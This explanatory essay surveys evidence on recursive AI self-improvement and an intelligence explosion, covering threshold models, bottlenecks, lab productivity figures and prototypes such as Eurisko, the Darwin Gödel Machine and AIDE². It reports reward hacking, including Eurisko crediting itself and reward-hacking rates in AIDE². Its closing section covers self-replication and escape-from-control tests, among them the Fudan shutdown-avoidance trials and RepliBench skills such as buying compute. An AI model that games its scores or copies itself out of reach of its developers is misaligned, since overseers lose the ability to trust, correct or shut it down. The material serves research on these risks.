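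The middle factor must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means a one-point gain in ECI has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, would make them roughly four times as productive. A gain of 15% per point would make them about nine times as productive.

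Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is very rough. They say they have almost no evidence for the middle factor and that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity figure and the 16 points do not quite correspond.

The survey figure also covers only people's work, which is one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If human work has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in that work multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per ECI point.

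Other uncertainties have the opposite effect. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, some covering only the first stage of training and others the whole process. Even if research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes a good deal depending on which estimate is right.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain required per ECI point |
|---|---|
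| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would already be enough.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If, in an extreme case, the first eight of the 16 points made no difference to productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was, on average, too weak to sustain itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it is much less informative about the newest models.

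### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by a different route. His version makes it easier to see how a company could cross the threshold without building a more capable model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ*a* / σ

The recursive gain, *a*, is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if there were no obstacles. Some of that gain is lost because AI-generated work fails its tests or never gets into the next system. The fraction that remains, χ (chi), lies between 0 and 1. σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress becomes harder.

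Suppose *a* is 3 and σ is 2. If half the gain survives, R is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2, or 0.75, and the effects of an improvement fade over successive development cycles. If the company gets better at testing and using its AI's work, and 80% of the gain survives, R is 1.2 and the effects compound.

Burtsev notes that a company can keep people in the process and still have a high χ if they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently, and that a highly autonomous system can have a low χ if its results keep failing.

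In practice, σ would probably rise above 2 as χ improved. Burtsev's simulations assume that progress gets steadily harder as AI nears the limits of the current research approach. With *a* at 3, his formulas give a σ of about 2.3 when χ reaches 0.8, so R is only 1.03, compared with 1.2 if σ had stayed at 2. R peaks at about 1.06 and then falls back below 1.

### Why fast progress is poor evidence

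Burtsev's formula does not include the overall pace of research. If a company doubles its pace by adding people and chips, R stays the same, because the company makes improvements twice as fast but also reaches the harder problems twice as fast. Rapid progress alone is therefore not enough to show that AI development has become self-amplifying. Self-amplification can also begin without a noticeable speedup, because when R is only slightly above 1, the extra growth is at first too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress.

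Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R is always below 1, but superintelligence arrives after 74 years instead of the 96 it would take without feedback. He chose the inputs to compare mechanisms, not to forecast dates.

Delay limits how fast amplification can go once it starts. An improvement cannot contribute to the next round of research until it is part of a working system, which Burtsev assumes takes half a year. With R at 1.2, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 a year, however many researchers the company employs. If the cycle took three months, the limit would be a factor of about 2.1 a year. Shortening the development cycle can therefore make runaway growth much faster without changing R.

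In the simplest equations, growth above the threshold reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord extends the point about delay by showing that this can't happen if each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, however short, although growth may still be faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less, so someone who thinks infinite growth is impossible can still worry about an explosion in their sense.

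### Laboratories below the threshold can exceed it together

Companies learn from one another by hiring each other's staff, reading each other's papers and using the same tools. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.8, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each laboratory's improvements also add 0.3 at the other, equal gains at both would lead to gains 1.1 times as large in the next cycle (0.8 + 0.3). Two pieces of uranium can behave the same way, because neutrons escaping from one can split atoms in the other.

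In Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that were each below the threshold but shared a lot got from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that shared less took 6.1 years, even though the strongest of them started right at the threshold. The inputs are again illustrative, but the mathematical point is general. An auditor who examined each AI company separately could correctly find every one below the threshold and miss that the industry as a whole had crossed it.

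### Human judgement as a bottleneck

The elasticities can fall as AI improves, because research also needs things that better AI does not automatically supply. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic called this a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process:

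overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *f*)

Here *s* is the share of the time that the part originally took, and *f* is how many times faster it has become. If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole process goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the process would go only twice as fast.

AI may also take over some work that people now regard as judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by people. Claude models from 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If that improvement carries over to choosing whole research projects, this bottleneck will weaken. It is still unclear which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

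### Compute and time as bottlenecks

New ideas in AI need testing, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. A million automated researchers would achieve little if most of them had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that such obstacles need not stop the loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their view that bottlenecks will slow AI progress but that there are plausible ways around them. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each generation of AI could make the next round of tests quicker and less compute-intensive. Progress could then keep accelerating with the same number of chips.

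The argument works if small experiments remain informative. But better algorithms also let a company train a more powerful model with the same chips, and researchers may have to test their ideas at close to that model's scale. Chan and colleagues report an analysis in which the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the compute used in the largest training runs. In that case, more efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck, and software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. They consider the evidence mixed, since developers can already extrapolate from very small models but may learn little from them about what works at the largest scales.

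Some algorithms also give large gains only at high compute. The Transformer is one example, and its gains at low compute are fairly small. If most future discoveries are like that, AI could find excellent new algorithms before there are enough chips to benefit from them. This is also a problem for the 15% threshold, which treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more compute.

Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues say the largest runs can last three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model repeatedly without starting again, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Ord expects the time needed to train a new generation to reach a minimum, which would end the most explosive kind of growth.

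In practice, compute can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is clearly already operating inside AI companies, and that it could accelerate progress even if the loop through algorithms stayed below the threshold. It is slower because it requires building chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

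### Data and the difference between narrow and broad ability

The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and programming, developers have found a partial substitute for this text. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which ones worked, and the model learns from the results. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can make a change and measure whether it helped.

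The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most other work is different, because nobody gets good at most things without practice and AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise. Learning more from each example would not help, because in most cases the relevant data do not exist. Simulations would not help much either, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at a task they did not yet understand.

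This is a good argument against expecting superhuman ability in every field soon after AI research is automated, but a weaker one against self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones need to feed back into research. AI could therefore improve quickly at machine learning and mathematics but slowly at less well-defined work. They add that a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which would spread the gains more widely. On the essay's reasoning, those algorithms would still need some examples.

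### Temporary growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI is likely to help more with some tasks than with others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units of compute to 55, and training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold gain reduces the total only to 50.5. Progress speeds up at first and then nearly stops because the other process still uses 50 units, just as code still needs review even when it is written faster.

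Some improvements also have little room to grow. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes far more. Autoresearch's tuning of small models is in the first group, since each result gets an automatic score after five minutes.

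A growth spurt can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts, so forecasters could not tell from an early measurement above the threshold how far the acceleration will go. The end of one spurt would not rule out another, because, as Burtsev notes, a scientific breakthrough could open up a new set of easy improvements.

### What the laboratories have reported

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

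These figures measure how much of the work is automated, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the existing work in no time and people did the rest as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be larger if AI also runs useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller if people spend a lot of time correcting its work. A rising share of automated work is consistent with both the "explosion" and the "fizzle" models that Toner and colleagues describe.

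Anthropic did not think the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported came close to doubling its overall rate of progress. It estimated that a doubling would take a gain about ten times as large, which would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes this estimate and strongly disagrees. Redwood Research thinks making researchers work 40 times as fast would do much more than double progress. It guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, and believes that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a figure of around eightfold.

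The disagreement is about how much the other inputs to research limit the benefit of faster researchers. If progress scales as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a real fourfold gain in that speed would multiply Anthropic's overall pace of progress by about 1.3 on Anthropic's own estimate, 1.6 on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 on Redwood Research's.

In November 2026, METR found that the pace of work on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, which fits the higher estimates better. But more models had been released by then, so the gain in researchers' speed may also have grown. A doubled pace does not establish that acceleration is self-sustaining. AI could double the speed of research once, and diminishing returns could then prevent the next model from speeding it up further.

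Chan and colleagues say that by September 2026 OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. An average across many tasks could therefore hide the ones that still require a person.

Compute use may be better evidence than either company's account of what its AI can do. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable to OpenAI's researchers. But the share must have started at 1% or less, and running more AI also adds an input to research, so progress may speed up even if the return to research has not improved.

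In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looks at signs from outside the laboratories. He finds that the price of compute may be rising, as he would expect if algorithms were improving quickly compared with the supply of chips, though there could be simpler causes, such as more customers. He concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

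### The 22-author paper of September 2026

Chan and 21 co-authors have made the most prominent recent case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research work within a few years. They say the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

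Chan and colleagues cite the work of Cunningham's team for that last judgement, so it does not independently support the 9% estimate. Eth and Davidson are also among the paper's 22 authors, so its optimism about overcoming bottlenecks partly repeats their earlier case.

The paper's own calculation covers what would happen after full automation, starting with the size of the workforce. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI system uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and assume that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

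These automated researchers would then improve the software they run on, which would increase their own number or ability. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a single quantity:

*r* = λ / β

λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with more research labour, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the effective workforce, and progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

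With average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* includes values below 1, which would mean that progress fades. The estimates may also be too high because compute grew rapidly in the period they cover. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make *r* higher.

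The estimate of λ is also surprising, because a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In the standard model that Ord describes, λ cannot exceed 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, β must be about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, progress does not accelerate at all. The prediction of a rapid explosion therefore depends on *r* being right, and the data behind that estimate are limited. One of its main inputs, the amount of research labour, was measured by counting people who published papers in each field.

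In August 2025, before most of the laboratories' figures appeared, METR asked forecasters about a milder outcome, in which the growth rate of effective compute (compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) triples by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave it 8%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report the data that would narrow this uncertainty, and to prepare ways of slowing automated research before they need them. They especially want to know how companies split their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham's team asks for the same breakdown, along with better measurements of algorithmic progress and of how much each new model contributes to research. Outsiders may soon have less evidence to work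 with. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use, out of public view.

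## What early self-improving systems have shown

Outsiders may soon see less of what happens inside AI companies, but researchers have published descriptions of self-improving programs since the 1970s. These programs are small enough that readers can tell which parts of itself each one could change, how its changes were judged, how much it improved, and why it stopped improving.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed Eurisko between 1976 and the early 1980s. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics by modifying pieces of code that defined mathematical concepts. It followed heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown explain that AM seems to have stalled because it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat therefore had Eurisko explore heuristics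 too, so that it could write better rules for its own use.

Getting Eurisko to discover useful heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that small changes to the code of his earlier program, AM, often produced useful mathematics because its programming language, LISP, was closely related to mathematics. Similar changes to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. Eurisko made progress only after Lenat designed a notation in which a small change to a rule usually gave another rule that made sense.

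In 1981 Eurisko won the American championship of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the program designed its fleet on principles it had discovered itself, "with some help" from Lenat. Lenat put his share of the credit at about 60%.

Eurisko scored every heuristic by its worth. One heuristic got a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, and Lenat had to make some code inaccessible to Eurisko to prevent this. He had also let Eurisko edit the code that controlled its own operation, but he reports that this "always resulted in bugs", partly, he thought, because Eurisko didn't know enough about programming. In the game Traveller, Eurisko eventually ran out of things to try.

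People still disagree about what Eurisko achieved. Yudkowsky once suggested that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Sceptics think Lenat won the tournament himself and used Eurisko for simulations that would have been tedious to do by hand. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Nobody can cleanly separate Lenat's contribution to the tournament win from the program's, so the failed edits to the control code are better evidence. They were the most direct test of whether Eurisko could improve its own ability to improve.

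### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and no human games to copy. Training adjusted its neural network to choose stronger moves and predict the winner, so its opponent improved as it did. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of self-play among earlier work on self-improving AI.

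Yudkowsky soon argued that the result was evidence for a sudden takeoff, because a fairly simple design had passed through the whole range of human skill in days without any of the knowledge that people had built up over centuries. Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated takeoff with him for years, replied that simple tools have long been superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and have never added up to general intelligence.

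Yudkowsky's point about speed has some merit. Those who expect AI to pass gradually through many thresholds assume that human ability covers a wide range, and AlphaGo Zero crossed that range in Go in under three days. But that was a single training run, and Go programs as a whole had taken decades to reach that level. People had also fixed AlphaGo Zero's learning method in advance, so it got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs. The rules of Go provided an exact measure of success that took very little computation, which most research doesn't have. DeepMind's longest reported run lasted 40 days, and what the network learned was useful only for Go.

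### The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of every version that still works. Versions with high scores are more likely to become the starting point for new ones, but any version can, so a change that looks bad at first can still lead to something better.

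The agent could change its tools and its way of working, but the language model inside it stayed the same. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent made practical improvements, such as giving itself a way to view only part of a file, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

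Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is good evidence that the better agents were also better at making improvements. But people had designed the process for choosing which versions to build on, and the system could not change it. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

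AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. AlphaEvolve worked on programs other than its own, but one was part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve uses. Google DeepMind reported that making this part 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies the part took up only about 5% of training time. The company called such gains moderate and said each round of this feedback loop took months.

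### Karpathy's loop and Anthropic's training-code task

In Karpathy's autoresearch, an AI agent could edit only a small model's training code, and each edit was scored automatically. Ord lists it among "minor examples" of AI partly automating AI research. The agent itself never changed during its two-day run, so there is no reason to expect faster progress from another two days. Progress would probably have slowed, because the easiest improvements were gone.

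Anthropic uses a similar task to compare its models. Each model receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and tries to make the code run as fast as possible. Clark gives the results in *Automating AI Research*. The last column of the table below converts them into the time needed for a job that originally took 100 minutes.

| Model | Date | Average speed-up | Time for the job |
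|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times | 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times | 6.1 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times | 3.3 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times | 1.9 minutes |

A person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The models' average speed-up on this task doubled about every 2.6 months, but the last improvement in the table saves less than a minute and a half of the original 100 minutes. The speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code was. Experts have already tuned the code that AI companies use for their largest models, so AlphaEvolve's 1% is probably a better guide to how much faster that code can still get.

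Amdahl's law also limits the benefit. If tuning such code takes up 5% of a project, doing it instantly would finish the project only 5% sooner. Skill at this task also doesn't guarantee skill at others. Opus 4.6 was far ahead of people at it but well behind them on PostTrainBench, which Clark also describes and in which an agent has to improve small language models through further training. By April 2026 the best systems, including Opus 4.6, scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions of the same small models that professional researchers had trained.

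Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he argues that it may not need to, because most progress in AI comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

### A test on unpublished research questions

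Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on the kind of research that automatic scores leave out. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. For each question, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 of model use and extra compute for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

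The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

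Two cases can show that something is possible. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but this happened in neither project. Two cases are much weaker evidence of what agents can't do. Even agents that succeeded on 78% of such questions would fail on two of them about 5% of the time. NeurIPS also rejects most submitted papers.

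The agents' logs are more informative than the count of rejections. The same weaknesses appeared in both projects, and most appeared again when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions using different software, so a poor choice of model or tools is less likely to explain them. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was near.

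They also acknowledge that they do not know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. If Clark is right that AI development is mostly engineering, agents that fail this test could still speed it up a great deal.

### Four questions to ask about a prototype

These cases suggest four questions about any self-improving system. Does each new version improve itself faster than the last one did? Do the gains transfer to other tasks? Who supplies the test that measures success? What happens when the system runs for longer?

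*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's eight-day experiment with a system called AIDE², in which one agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's code. The system adopted a rewrite only if it beat the best score so far on a set of research tasks. It adopted seven, which together raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

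However, Weco's human-built agent, rather than the improved agent, wrote all 99 proposals, so the seven gains aren't evidence that a better agent makes better improvements. Srikanth and colleagues later gave the job to one of the evolved agents. It produced further gains, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at the job than the human-built agent. Whether better agents make better improvements is the most important of the four questions for runaway growth, and the best answer so far still comes from the comparison Zhang and colleagues made with a fixed rewriter.

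*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems that can modify themselves and also edit the procedure they use to do so. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers another newer design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by the performance of the versions descended from it.

A string of successive improvements can look like compounding when it is only trial and error. Suppose a program produces 100 versions whose scores are unrelated random numbers. The tenth version has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one-in-100 chance. The expected number of new records after the first version is therefore:

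1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE² set seven new records in its main run, and two and four in two other runs, an average of 4.3 per run. The comparison is rough, because some rewrites crashed and got no score, and each rewrite built on the best version so far. But the number of records alone gives no reason to think the gains were compounding.

The evidence that gains transfer to new tasks is stronger. The final AIDE² agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the run, including one on weather-forecasting software, a subject absent from the original tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains transferred less evenly. The agent it evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, but the one it evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. All these tasks are scored automatically, so success on them doesn't show that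 the gains would extend to work that can't be scored this way, such as choosing a research question.

In each of these prototypes, people chose the test of success. Lenat observed in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1981) that a program can most easily get the results of its own experiments in fields that people can completely formalise inside a machine, such as mathematics, programming and games. Successes since then have come largely from the same fields. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) expects automation to favour AI capabilities research over safety research for a similar reason, since it is easier to score whether a model can write a program than whether it is honest.

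Agents can also raise their scores on an automatic test without doing the intended job, which researchers call reward hacking. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic was an early case. AIDE² guards against this by preventing the agents it rewrites from seeing the scores it uses for selection. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% over the run, which is lower than the human-built agent's 39% but still high.

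AI reviewers might eventually provide a test for open-ended research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer found many of the flaws that human experts later criticised. But it rejected every draft, and both papers deserved rejection, so the study does not show whether the reviewer would recognise a good paper.

Extending a run is an expensive but simple way to look for compounding. If each gain makes the next one larger or quicker, the second half of a run should produce more than the first. In AIDE²'s main run, five of the seven successful rewrites came in the first half, and none of the last 14 proposals succeeded. Seven successes are too few to prove a slowdown, but they show no sign of acceleration. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, some after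 only a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often make their answers worse by revising them.

### Sixty years without a sustained case

El Louadi argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that this record should make people sceptical. He finds no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. In his account, every attempt made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, while human researchers supplied every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025.

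None of the prototypes described here contradicts his main claim, but he overstates the pattern. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which came out six months before his article, kept improving well beyond its second round. He also treats shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, as evidence of diminishing returns. But gains on a percentage scale shrink as scores approach 100%, even if models keep improving at the same rate.

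The main reply is that earlier systems lacked the general ability to succeed, so their failure is weak evidence about newer ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write that large language models appear to be the first plausible basis for recursive self-improvement, but that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. Lenat's diagnosis of Eurisko supports this reply. He blamed its failure to rewrite its control code partly on its poor grasp of programming, whereas AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

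Anyone who accepts this reply should also stop counting Eurisko and AlphaGo Zero as evidence that an explosion is likely. That leaves a relevant record only a few years long. In the most direct tests so far, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², the runs lasted days or weeks and the underlying language models never changed. This record is too short to support much confidence that an explosion is likely or unlikely.

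### How 25 researchers divided

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the recent results. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 expressed both views. The two views are compatible, because AI could develop faster than people can understand or control it, a worry raised in 17 interviews, even without explosive growth. Only one or two participants rejected recursive self-improvement outright (the paper gives both numbers).

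Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another. More sceptical participants pointed out that these companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Both explanations are plausible, and there is no way to tell from the interviews which matters more. The proportions also don't represent the whole field, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

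One company researcher described a "bootstrapping level", which a model would reach once it could do things like evaluate its own answers. After that, human time would no longer limit progress. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. Later results from Kirgis and colleagues best fit this last view, because the agents began with sensible hypotheses and then abandoned them on poor evidence.

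## Early evidence that AI systems could escape control

An AI system could escape human control without improving itself, so researchers test for escape and self-improvement separately. Much of their work on escape is about self-replication, in which a system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. If the system's developers cannot access that computer, they can't simply switch the copy off.

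A demonstration of copying foretells a loss of control only if four conditions hold. The system can copy itself, it does so unprompted, each copy survives people's efforts to stop it for long enough to make more, and the copies therefore spread. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, separate capability, which is whether a system succeeds if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries at all. The conditions fit into one formula:

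new copies per copy = share of copies that try × attempts before shutdown × chance that an attempt succeeds

The three factors on the right correspond to propensity, persistence and capability. Their product works like *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor, so the population grows if the product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Most published tests measure only capability. Propensity matters less if a person releases the system on purpose, because that person can instruct it to copy itself.

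### The Fudan "red line"

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University claimed that AI could already copy itself. They gave two AI systems ten attempts each at setting up a separate, working copy without human help. The system running on a model from Meta succeeded five times, and the one running on a model from Alibaba succeeded nine times. Both models were weaker than the best of the period. The team warned that such systems could eventually "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings".

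*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the models copied themselves but calls the capability rather trivial. The researchers had told the models to do so, and the job took about 30 routine steps, such as copying files, running programs and checking for errors. Even in a test of "shutdown avoidance", the instructions told the model to replicate. The trials are therefore evidence that the models can copy themselves, but not that they would do so without being told. Nor are they evidence that the copies could survive attempts to stop them, since nobody tried. The essay adds that METR's definition of autonomous replication also requires a system to earn money and use it to get more computing power.

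Ten trials are also very few. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The Fudan team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), presents the work as the first test of the whole task, where other researchers had tested only parts of it. Testing the whole task is an advantage, since a system might manage every part separately and still fail to put them together. But as Air and colleagues point out, the Fudan systems already had access to the target computer, so they could skip gaining access, which may be the hardest part.

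### AISI's tests of the separate parts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

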